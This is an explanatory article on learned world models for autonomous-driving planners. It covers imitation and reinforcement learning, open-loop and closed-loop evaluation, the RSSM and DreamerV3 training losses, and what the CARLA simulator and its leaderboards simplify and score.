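# World models for planning in autonomous driving, and CARLA as a test of robustness and transfer to real roads

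## How driving software is trained and tested

Autonomous driving software reads cameras and other sensors several times a second and controls the car's steering, throttle and brake. Its planner decides where the car goes next. Much recent research gives the planner a world model, a neural network that predicts how the traffic scene will change if the car takes a given action. The software can then compare several plans before choosing one, or train on the predictions without a car. Researchers do much of this work in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and then have to determine whether good results there carry over to real roads. World models build on older methods of training driving software and have most of the same problems.

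### Driving as a repeated decision

A self-driving car on a two-way street comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. To get past, it has to cross into the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. The observation is the sensor data at that moment, such as camera images and the car's own speed. The state is the whole situation, including whatever the sensors miss, such as a pedestrian standing behind the van. The action is a steering angle and a pedal position, or a short path for the next few seconds. The policy is the function that turns the observation into the action.

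The car's next observation depends partly on what it just did. If it edged out, its cameras can now see past the van, and the oncoming driver may have slowed down. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because its answer to one photograph does not change the next.

A reward is a score for a single step, which depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole drive, and designers rank policies by their average return. Suppose that a car earns 100 points for reaching the end of the street and loses 1 point each second, and that a crash ends the drive with a total of −1,000. Pulling out at once takes 20 seconds and carries a 2% risk of a crash, so its expected return is 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 58.4. If we assume that waiting for the oncoming car takes 8 seconds longer and carries no risk, its return is 100 −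 28 = 72, so waiting is the better policy.

If a crash instead totals −200, pulling out scores higher than the alternative, 74.4 to 72, even though the street is the same. The two choices tie when a crash scores −320. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends calculating these tie points and comparing them with the risk that people would actually accept, because an optimiser can do no better than the measure it optimises.

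### Learning from a demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a demonstrator did, so it needs no reward. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, researchers collect pairs of observations and actions and adjust a network until its outputs are close to the demonstrator's actions. Training does not require any crashes, and recordings of human driving are plentiful.

When a policy trained to imitate a demonstrator drives, its own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. This is called covariate shift. For example, the demonstrator may always have swung out early and passed a van with a metre to spare. If the policy turns a little late, it ends up close to the van's bumper, at an angle that appears nowhere in the recordings. Its next action is then more or less a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the situations it was trained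 on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the number of mistakes to expect from the clone in a drive. Let ε be the chance that the clone errs in a situation the demonstrator would meet, and T the number of decisions in the drive. The clone has T chances to make a first mistake, and up to T further decisions may then fall in unfamiliar situations, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600. With an error rate of one in 10,000, isolated mistakes would average 0.06 per drive, while the bound allows 36. That is a worst case, and many small drifts are harmless. But the quadratic growth does occur on some problems, so low error on the recordings does little to guarantee good driving.

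Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The half-trained policy drives, the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. The bound then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small. In a simulator, an automated demonstrator can easily supply these labels. On a street, DAgger would mean letting a half-trained policy steer towards the van while a human says what they would have done.

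An imitator can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, a failure called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network whose input image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to respond to a pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

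De Haan and colleagues reproduce an actual comparison of two policies driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which shows the same pattern. The policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it drove worse. It went only 54% as far as the other policy and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

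More data can have the same effect. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained clones in CARLA on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations. A car that is stationary in the recordings, such as at a red light, is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clones learned to associate low speed with no throttle. Some stopped and never started again. The share of test drives that failed this way grew with the amount of training data. Training on 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions, since the additional hours mostly repeated similar situations. Also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

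There is some dispute over whether causal confusion is a separate problem or just covariate shift. The two are related because the brake light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, so relying on the light does no harm until the policy's own actions break the link. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, because each known instance has required either its own fix or querying the demonstrator during training, which is burdensome.

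### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, collects rewards, and shifts towards actions that led to higher returns. It practises in the situations its own driving produces, so it has no demonstrator's path to drift away from, but it has to fail often to learn. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy in CARLA on 300 million samples, compared with 1 to 10 million in earlier reinforcement learning for driving. At ten decisions a second, 300 million samples is almost a year of non-stop driving. Every collision ended the practice run, and the policy learned from these failures to avoid collisions.

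Driving software can't safely learn from large numbers of failures on public roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives this as the reason for using simulators, and adds that CARLA, with its detailed graphics, is slow for training on this scale. Faster simulators, such as Gigaflow and PufferDrive, run hundreds of thousands of steps a second, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). They let the software fail often without endangering anyone, but all of its learning then takes place in an artificial world.

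The second weakness is the reward. Most of the value of a drive comes at its end, so it is hard to tell which of several thousand actions deserve the credit. Designers therefore add hints about how to drive to the reward, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. Some of those rewards penalised any overlap with the opposite lane, which discourages a car from passing a van that blocks its way.

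Jaeger and colleagues found that an older reward for CARLA led some policies to sit through green lights and wait for the next red. The car earned reward at every step for driving at the target speed, which is zero at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones. The replacement reward is the percentage of the route covered in each step, multiplied by penalties for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run, so the car can earn no more reward. The percentages for a route add up to at most 100%, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

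### Modular and end-to-end systems

A traditional driving system is modular. A perception module detects, say, a stopped van and an oncoming car, a prediction module forecasts their motion, a planning module picks a path, and a control module follows it. Because each module has its own task, engineers can usually trace a failure to one of them. The system is weakest where one module passes its results to the next, because useful information can be lost there. For example, the perception module might pass on a box labelled "van, stationary" and discard the flashing hazard lights, which were the best clue that the van would not move off.

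An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensors to a path or controls, with the final driving task as its objective. Many current systems still contain recognisable maps, objects and forecasts, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that these systems are end-to-end because those parts are trained together to improve the plan. Joint training makes it harder to find out which part was responsible when the car makes a mistake, and the network may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the brake light.

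Driving software often represents the scene internally as a bird's-eye view, a map-like picture from above that shows lanes, vehicles and free space. Distances and gaps are easier to read from this view than from a camera image. A simulator can draw it exactly, but a real car has to estimate it from its sensors, with errors.

Exact facts of that kind are privileged information, which the simulator has but a real car's sensors do not supply. The reinforcement learner in *CaRL* used a privileged bird's-eye view. The demonstrator in the experiments of Codevilla and colleagues was a program that knew the map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It slowed for pedestrians 5 to 15 metres ahead and stopped for any who were closer. Researchers often train a teacher with privileged information first, then train a student to imitate it using only camera images.

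A student model can learn to drive by imitating an expert with perfect knowledge of the scene, but only up to a point. If the expert brakes for a child hidden behind a van, the student's training data contain a sharp stop with no visible cause, and the student may link the stop to an irrelevant detail in the image. Guan and colleagues conclude that an expert with perfect knowledge can be a poor teacher, and that a slightly more cautious one with realistic sensors may be easier to learn from.

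### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation gives a policy recorded observations and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs don't affect the next recorded frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the outputs move the car, and the policy has to handle the situations that result.

Open-loop tests are quick and use real sensor data, but closeness to a recording is a poor measure of safety. For example, a recording might show a driver passing a stopped van at a steady 8 metres per second with half a metre to spare. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions, here measured at eight points half a second apart. One plan matches the recording except at two points beside the van, where it runs 0.6 metres closer and hits the van. Its error is 2 × 0.6 ÷ 8 = 0.15 metres. Another plan brakes smoothly and stops safely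 behind the van after 12 metres, to let a distant oncoming car through. After four seconds it is 20 metres behind the recorded car, and its average error exceeds 8 metres, more than fifty times that of the plan that crashes.

The mismatch also appears in real systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven systems. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end design, had the lowest displacement error but the second-lowest closed-loop score in CARLA. Seven systems is a small sample, but the result is consistent with covariate shift. An open-loop test only puts the policy in situations that the human driver reached, so it cannot measure what happens after the policy's first mistake.

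NAVSIM is a benchmark that sits between the two kinds of test. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, the policy receives one real scene from a recording and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan in a bird's-eye view, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion and do not react. The score measures the outcome instead of the resemblance to the human:

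score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area, and a zero on either makes the whole score zero. The other terms are progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). The plan that clips the van scores 0. If 32 metres of safe progress were possible, the plan that stops after 12 metres scores 0.375 for progress and, with full marks on the other terms, 0.74 overall, so it now ranks higher.

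The choice of scenes matters as much as the scoring formula. About three quarters of the scenarios in nuScenes, a popular dataset for open-loop tests, involve simple straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera input, matched the best displacement errors there. *NAVSIM* filters out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, driving that way scores about 21 out of 100, while human drivers score roughly 95. By January 2026 *Driving on Registers* reported a system close to the human level, so the original version of NAVSIM has little room left to separate the best systems from other good ones.

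Its main limitation is that other traffic does not react to the car. If the car cuts in front of the oncoming vehicle, that vehicle carries on as recorded, and the test ends before a small error has time to grow. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version that partly addresses this. Other vehicles now respond by a simple rule. In a second stage, the policy plans again from artificially rendered views up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path, and the views nearest to where its first plan ended count most. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage version. Those closed-loop runs lasted eight seconds and gave the planners exact positions instead of camera images, so the agreement is weaker evidence about long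 drives with real sensors.

Even the original score tracks closed-loop results in CARLA fairly well. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, where 1 would mean identical order. One exception was SafeDrive, a very cautious system that came third on NAVSIM and fifth in CARLA. This is probably because driving slightly too slowly barely lowers the score over four seconds, but over several minutes it can lead to a missed green light, a penalty for slowness and finally a failure to finish in time.

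### Two gaps

Closed-loop tests in a simulator can show more than NAVSIM can, but their results depend on how closely the simulator matches real driving. If the software also practices in a world model, the simulator and the world model can each differ from reality.

The first gap is between the learned model and the simulator or recordings it learned from. A world model is an approximation, and Guan and colleagues warn that its predictions may fail in the rare situations where planning needs them most. The second, the reality gap, is between the simulator and the road. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard CARLA benchmarks use traffic scenes configured by hand, which can differ from real traffic. They rebuilt 15 real intersections inside CARLA and filled them with 800 scenes from roadside video. The traffic is more realistic because the vehicles follow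 recorded paths, but it is less realistic in another respect because they do not react to the car under test.

In the van example, a world model trained in CARLA might predict that the oncoming car will brake if the software pulls out. If the oncoming car in CARLA keeps its speed instead, a test there can expose the error as a collision. If it does brake but a real driver would not, the software would pass that test every time, even though the model's prediction is wrong for real roads.

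## What a latent dynamics model learns

In the notation of Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, with x for the observation, a world model is a distribution

p(sₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, r the reward, a the action and t the time step. The vertical bar means "given", and p is a probability distribution, because the same action can have more than one outcome. In traffic the sensors miss part of the state, so the software must estimate s from its past observations and actions.

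A latent dynamics model is a world model in which s is a latent state, a compact list of numbers that a neural network computes from the sensor data. The model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action without producing an image in between, so each prediction takes little computation. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its model a bird's-eye view of CARLA with 15 layers of 192 by 192 cells, or 552,960 values, and reduces it to a latent state of 256 values. The saved computation matters because the planner compares 135 candidate plans every tenth of a second.

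### The recurrent state-space model

The best-known latent dynamics model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as part of PlaNet, a program that learned simulated control tasks from images. The equations below come from DreamerV3, a later program described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). The sign ~ means "drawn from".

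| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Memory | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) |
| Predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ ∣ hₜ) |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ ∣ hₜ, xₜ) |
| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) |
| Reward head | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) |
| Termination head | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) |

Suppose the car is following another car and has just braked lightly. The model first updates its memory, h, using the old h, the braking action and the old value of z, the random part of the state. This update is deterministic and does not use the new camera image. From the new h alone, the predictor then gives a probability distribution for the new z, which might put the gap to the car ahead at about 20 metres.

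Next the image arrives. The encoder receives both the image and h, and gives its own distribution for z, perhaps centred on 18 metres. The model draws a value of z from the encoder's distribution, and h and z together form the latent state. The last three networks work from that state. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the termination head predicts whether the drive continues, which it would not after a crash. (In a real latent state no single number has to stand for the gap. The example pretends that one does, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

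During imagination, the encoder has no new image to process, so the model draws z from the predictor instead, feeds it back into the memory with the next action, and repeats. The predictor's accuracy therefore limits the accuracy of a rollout. Two of the three terms in the training loss bring the outputs of the predictor and the encoder closer together.

The model needs z to represent more than one future for the same sequence of actions, such as when an oncoming driver may or may not brake. It also has h because information stored only in z would pass through a random draw at every step, and the fact that a pedestrian walked behind a van three seconds ago would tend to get lost. In theory the network could learn to make parts of z perfectly certain and store that fact there, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. In their PlaNet experiments, good planning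 required both h and z.

The stochastic state z is also a bottleneck, since everything the model takes from an image has to pass through it. In *ARROW* (2026), a program built on DreamerV3, z consists of 32 choices with 32 options each. Each choice holds at most 5 bits, so z holds at most 160 bits, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits. The encoder can therefore pass on only what is new and important, and h has to supply the rest.

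### The training loss

DreamerV3 trains all these parts together on recorded experience. The loss for one time step is

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

with the terms

prediction = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

dynamics = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction term is large when the decoder and the two heads gave a low probability to the image, reward or ending that occurred. The other terms measure how far the predictor's distribution p is from the encoder's distribution q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over values drawn from q. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat whatever is inside its brackets as fixed. The dynamics term therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, and the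 representation term moves the encoder towards the predictor.

In the example, the predictor puts the gap at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 2. With the image, the encoder puts it at 18 metres with a standard deviation of 1. For two normal distributions, with μ₁ and σ₁ for the encoder and μ₂ and σ₂ for the predictor,

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) ÷ (2σ₂²) − ½

which comes to ln 2 + (1 + 4) ÷ 8 − 0.5, or about 0.82 nats. Overconfidence raises the figure sharply. If the predictor had given the same 20 metres with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the divergence would be 8.8 nats.

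The dynamics term lowers the predictor's mean from 20 metres towards 18. At first it also widens the predictor's spread a little, because the best spread for a mean that is 2 metres off is √5, or about 2.2 metres. But the same memory h may come before a gap of 18 metres on one drive and 21 on another, depending on what the driver ahead does. Over many drives the predictor learns a distribution that covers these cases, and its spread reflects how unpredictable that driver is.

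The representation term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder the other way, towards 20 metres and a wider spread. The prediction term counteracts this, because the decoder can draw the car ahead at the right size only if the latent state encodes the true gap. Together, the two terms favour latent states that omit details that are hard to predict and contribute little to the reconstruction.

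If this pressure were too strong, the encoder could output the same z for every image. The predictor would then match it perfectly, but the state would contain no information about the road. DreamerV3 guards against this with free bits, the "max(1, …)" in the formulas. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, both matching terms stay constant and stop changing the network. If the gap were the only component of z, its divergence of 0.82 nats would be below the threshold, and the two terms would have no effect. In practice z has many components whose divergences add up, so the gap still affects training as long as the others contribute more than 0.18 nats.

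The matching terms compare predictions only one step ahead, but planning requires predictions many steps ahead. The PlaNet paper therefore also tested a loss that matched longer predictions. This loss helped several other dynamics models but was unnecessary for the RSSM. Small errors can still build up over a long rollout.

### From a racing game to current models

Schmidhuber described controllers with a learned predictor of future inputs as early as 1990. The modern line of work starts with *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber built such a system for a simple top-down racing game. They recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained the parts one after another. One network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next 32. A controller with 867 parameters then chose the actions. With only the compressed frame as input, it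 drove unsteadily and averaged 632 points. When it also received the recurrent network's memory, it averaged 906, above the 900 points at which the game counts as solved.

Their encoder processed each frame in isolation, while an RSSM's encoder also receives the memory, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). PlaNet gave its encoder the memory and trained the parts together. It chose actions by searching over possible sequences, and needed about 200 times less practice than A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model. Its successor, Dreamer, replaced the search with a policy trained in imagination. DreamerV2 changed z from continuous to discrete, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), and DreamerV3 made training stable enough to use the same settings on more than 150 tasks. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) then applied DreamerV3's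 equations to CARLA.

The RSSM is still in use, though its memory now comes in several forms. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on three Dreamer-type programs. One uses the original recurrent network, one uses a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models), and one uses a structured state-space model, which handles long sequences.

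Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), departs much further from the original. A tokenizer first learns to compress video frames into small sets of continuous numbers, called tokens, by reconstructing frames with up to 90% of their patches missing. The tokenizer then stays fixed, and a transformer replaces both the memory and the predictor. Training has no KL term. Instead, it mixes random noise into the tokens, and the transformer learns to remove the noise using the earlier frames and actions. To predict a new frame, the transformer starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes, where typical diffusion models need 64 or more. Different starting noise can lead to different futures, which was the purpose of z.

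Dreamer 4 also guards against causal confusion, in which imitation learners rely on the wrong cue. The policy receives the player's current task as an input, but the part of the network that predicts the future does not. Otherwise its predictions could come to depend on the player's task instead of the buttons pressed. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, a task of more than 20,000 actions, entirely from recordings. Learning this way is relevant to driving because practising with a half-trained policy is dangerous.

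SAFER, a current example in CARLA, uses a transformer that receives the last 16 observations and the actions between them, covering 1.6 seconds, together with a plan for the next 16 steps. It predicts all 16 future latent states in one pass, with a mask that prevents each predicted state from depending on later actions. Output heads predict the reward, whether the drive continues, and the risk of a collision. Because very different situations can earn the same reward, another head predicts the physical quantities behind it, such as the car's speed and the appropriate speed for the hazards ahead.

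This model has no decoder and no stochastic state, so it predicts one future for each plan. If an oncoming driver is equally likely to brake or to carry on, training pushes the predicted state to a point between the two outcomes that may match neither. The risk head can still learn to treat these states as dangerous, which may be enough for choosing a plan.

### The main design choices

The latent state can be a single vector or a spatial grid. SAFER uses a vector of 256 numbers, which is fast to process but has no fixed place for, say, the left lane. A grid keeps a separate list of numbers for each part of the image or map, which preserves the layout of the scene. Among the driving world models catalogued in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), those for planning mostly use vectors, while those that generate sensor data mostly use grids or similar spatial layouts.

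The drawback of a grid is its size. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a grid in which each image patch has 1,024 numbers. Earlier models that predicted such grids directly needed over a minute to plan for a single scene. *AD-E2E-JEPA* reduces the number of patches by a factor of 16 and the numbers per patch to 256, so the model has 1/64 as many numbers to predict.

Another choice is whether to reconstruct images. Reconstruction forces the latent state to include details of appearance that do not matter for planning, as *MORE* (2026) notes. It can also miss things that do matter. In a frame of 512 by 320 pixels, a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall covers 0.15% of the image, so a decoder can leave the pedestrian out and still have a low reconstruction error. The video model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) addresses this with a loss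 that gives extra weight to the regions around other road users.

Joint-embedding models predict features without reconstructing the image. An encoder turns the next image into a list of features, a predictor estimates those features from the current ones and the action, and the loss compares the two lists. The model doesn't have to predict the pattern of leaves on a tree if its features leave it out. But the encoder is more likely to produce the same output for every image, a failure called representation collapse, because there is no decoder that has to reconstruct the image from the features.

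One remedy is to take an encoder that has already learned from a large collection of images and keep it frozen, so that the targets cannot collapse. Zhu and colleagues do this with an encoder called DINOv3, but the network that shrinks their grid still has to learn, and it could collapse. They therefore add a term called SIGReg. It takes the features of many different scenes, projects them onto random directions and penalises the result if it does not look like a bell curve. Identical features for every scene would form a single spike and incur a large penalty. LeWorldModel, which *stable-worldmodel* (2026) sets out, trains its encoder and predictor with only these two terms:

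loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(z)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. In the DreamerV3 experiments, Hafner and colleagues tested 14 tasks and blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. However, DreamerV3 had to learn its image encoder from scratch. A model with a good pretrained encoder, such as SAFER or AD-E2E-JEPA, starts with useful features and needs a decoder less. A decoder also lets engineers check the model's predictions by viewing them as images.

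The last choice is between continuous and discrete states. Suppose the gap in two seconds will be 40 metres if the oncoming driver brakes and 10 metres otherwise. If both outcomes are equally likely, a single bell curve fitted to them has its centre at 25 metres, which will not happen, while a discrete state can give each outcome its own probability. Later layers of the network can still turn a bell curve into two separate outcomes. DreamerV2 improved its results by using discrete states. Dreamer 4 returned to continuous ones, and Zeng and Dong report that in Orbis, a model that generates driving video, continuous states stayed stable for longer than discrete ones. However, these newer models generate their continuous states from noise, a method that can represent several separate outcomes without discrete states.

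### World models and their neighbours

A traffic forecaster uses other road users' past movements to predict where they will go. It leaves out the car's own action, so it gives the same forecast whether the car pulls out or waits. *ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a merge while another enters from a ramp. The car may be able to keep its speed or slow down, and each choice leaves the other driver a different gap a few seconds later. A world model has to predict both gaps. The paper adds that predicting an outcome is different from judging it. Even if the model predicts both gaps correctly, the software still has to weigh the extra clearance against the lost progress, which is why latent models have reward heads or a separate scoring network.

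A video generator that takes no action as input can produce plausible footage, but it cannot be used to compare actions. One that takes a given path for the car as input counts as a world model, though it predicts images and the latent dynamics models above predict only states. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are world models. Some of the disagreement is about the term itself, which in reinforcement learning usually means a learned transition function with a reward predictor, but elsewhere can mean any general-purpose simulator.

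A hand-built simulator such as CARLA responds to actions according to rules that programmers wrote. They can look up why a simulated car braked, and the rules still apply to actions no one has tried. A learned model doesn't need anyone to write rules for how drivers behave, but its behaviour depends on its training data.

The form of the action also affects what a model has to learn. SAFER's model receives steering and pedal commands, so it has to learn how the car responds to them. Zhu and colleagues define an action as the change in the car's position and heading from one frame to the next, so their model is given the car's motion and only has to predict how the scene changes. If the brakes work poorly on a wet road, the error comes from the assumption, made outside the model, that the car can move as the action specifies.

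Driving software uses world models to train policies, as in Think2Drive and Raw2Drive, and to compare candidate plans, but they have several other uses. A model that generates sensor data can serve as a learned simulator for testing a separate policy, or supply extra training scenes of rare events. Some systems predict future features only during training, because learning to do so improves the features that the policy uses. Zeng and Dong also include models that support step-by-step reasoning, such as FutureX, which runs predictions only when a scene is complicated.

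A world model used for planning must rank good plans above bad ones, even if it gets the details wrong, while one used as a simulator must generate realistic sensor data.

### A model trained only on good driving

A planner might use a model trained on thousands of hours of careful driving to predict what happens if the car steers off the road. The model still meets the definition of a world model, because it accepts the steering angle and returns a next state, but nothing in its training determined what that state should be. The loss only compares predictions with what followed in the recordings, where no car left the road. The same is true of models that predict a separate future for each candidate plan. In the training method of Song and colleagues, only the path the human driver took has a recorded future to compare against.

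The model may still predict the outcome correctly, because it has data on grass verges and on steering, and networks often combine such things correctly. It may also have learned to ignore the driver's actions. If careful drivers always brake when the gap falls below 15 metres, the model can predict the slowdown in the recordings from the gap just as well as from the braking. A model that has learned to rely on the gap alone will predict a safe stop even for a plan that keeps accelerating.

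*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes a similar test, using dashcam footage of 100 real crashes instead of road departures. Vista and GEM, two models that generate driving video and were trained almost entirely on safe driving, received the image from half a second before each collision and the path the car actually took. People who watched the generated videos saw a collision in 9% of the scenes for Vista and 12% for GEM. When there was no collision, most often the car had departed from the given path, for example by slowing down, as it would if the model ignored the action. In other videos, the vehicle ahead vanished or kept pace so that the gap never closed.

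A new model, trained on ordinary driving and 6,194 crash clips, produced the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also produced false collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. Besides its training data, the new model differed in using the loss that emphasises other road users. Its crash clips also came from the same collection as the test scenes. However, its low rate of false collisions makes it unlikely that the model simply associates that kind of footage with accidents.

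A world model is dependable only within its coverage, which is Qu and colleagues' term for the states and actions represented in its data. Ha and Schmidhuber's random drives happened to include bad driving, whereas Qu and colleagues generated it deliberately for SAFER. They let half-trained policies drive in a simulator, made a competent policy brake too late or hold the throttle too long, and recorded the results, including crashes.

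## The CARLA simulator and how it scores driving

Recording a half-trained policy as it crashes is practical only in a simulator, and driving researchers mostly use CARLA. They also compare finished systems on its test routes. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what CARLA simulates, which events the tests include and how the scoring formula counts mistakes.

### What CARLA computes

CARLA runs as two programs, a server and a client. The server simulates the town and everything in it. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built the server on Unreal Engine, software made for video games. The client is the researcher's own program, which connects the driving software to the simulated town.

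At each time step, which might last a twentieth of a second, the client sends a steering angle and pedal positions. A physics engine on the server works out how the car moves in response and whether it hits anything. Another component, the traffic manager, drives the other vehicles, and the pedestrians keep walking. The server also renders the view from each camera on the car and calculates the readings of the other sensors, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It then sends all of this back to the client.

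The other cars follow simple rules. In the first version they kept to their lanes, obeyed speed limits and traffic lights, and tried not to hit anyone. Pedestrians chose their routes using a map that weighted every location to favour pavements and marked crossings. They mostly stayed on these, but could cross the road anywhere.

The client can also change conditions such as the number of cars, the position of the sun and the amount of rain. It can request privileged information, such as the distance to the object in each pixel or the position of every vehicle.

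### Versions

CARLA began at the end of 2016 and had its first public release in November 2017, according to *CARLA 0.9.1* (germanros, 2018). That version had two small towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and its only real sensor was the camera. The current version, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 and has 15 maps, 26 vehicle models and 37 pedestrian models, according to the CARLA home page. TIER IV (2026), which develops the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to the release on 17 November.

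Most published scores come from older versions of CARLA. The first version on Unreal Engine 5, released in December 2024, had more realistic lighting and a new physics engine but lacked much that the benchmarks need. It had permanent daylight and only one of the existing towns (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). Researchers who needed rain or the other towns had to stay on the Unreal Engine 4 version, which received another update in September 2025. Version 1.0 restores all the maps and changeable weather.

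### What CARLA simplifies

The scripted traffic is probably the largest simplification. Some tests put the car behind an obstacle on a two-way street, like the parked van in the earlier example. Li and colleagues report that in these tests CARLA picks the speed of the oncoming cars at random, typically from 8 to 18 metres per second, and the gaps between them from 15 to 50 metres. At the highest speed, the smallest gap passes in 15 ÷ 18 = 0.83 seconds, which is hardly enough time to get around an obstacle. They also describe the traffic at junctions as very aggressive, because it does not make room for the car. Many human drivers would slow down, so CARLA can be harder than a real street in this respect, even though its drivers are much more predictable.

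Other simplifications make driving easier. In the versions on Unreal Engine 4, rain changes the camera images but doesn't make the road slippery. In the synchronous mode that the official tests use, the server waits for the client's response before it computes the next step. If driving software needs half a second to choose an action, the simulated car doesn't move during that time, while a real car at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres. CARLA also has a small range of objects. A network can see every one of its vehicle models many times during training, which is impossible on real roads.

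CARLA's images still look artificial. CARLA 1.0 can connect to NVIDIA's NuRec, which turns recorded drives into scenes for the simulator, and to NVIDIA's Cosmos world models, which restyle CARLA's video to look like real footage. Neither tool changes how the scripted drivers behave.

### From simple trips to hard scenarios

The first CARLA test, in the 2017 paper, had four tasks: driving straight, making one turn, navigating through an empty town, and navigating with traffic. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time, even if it ran red lights or broke speed limits. Policies were trained in one town and tested in both that town and a second one, partly in weather that was not used in training.

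A public ranking, Leaderboard 1.0, followed in September 2020 (CARLA, 2020). It gives the car a route of about a kilometre and penalises it for collisions and for breaking traffic rules. Along the way the car meets only about ten types of scenario, which are scripted events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA's Autopilot, a rule-based program of a few hundred lines, could achieve a nearly perfect result.

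Leaderboard 2.0 came out in November 2022 with 39 more scenario types. In one, roadworks block the car's lane on a two-way street, so the car has to wait for a gap, drive around them in the opposite lane and quickly return to its own lane. The routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long, with around 60 scenarios each. The CARLA team supplied recordings of humans completing the scenarios, but more than a year later Li and colleagues knew of no one else who had published a success. Entries on the public ranking scored below 10 out of 100.

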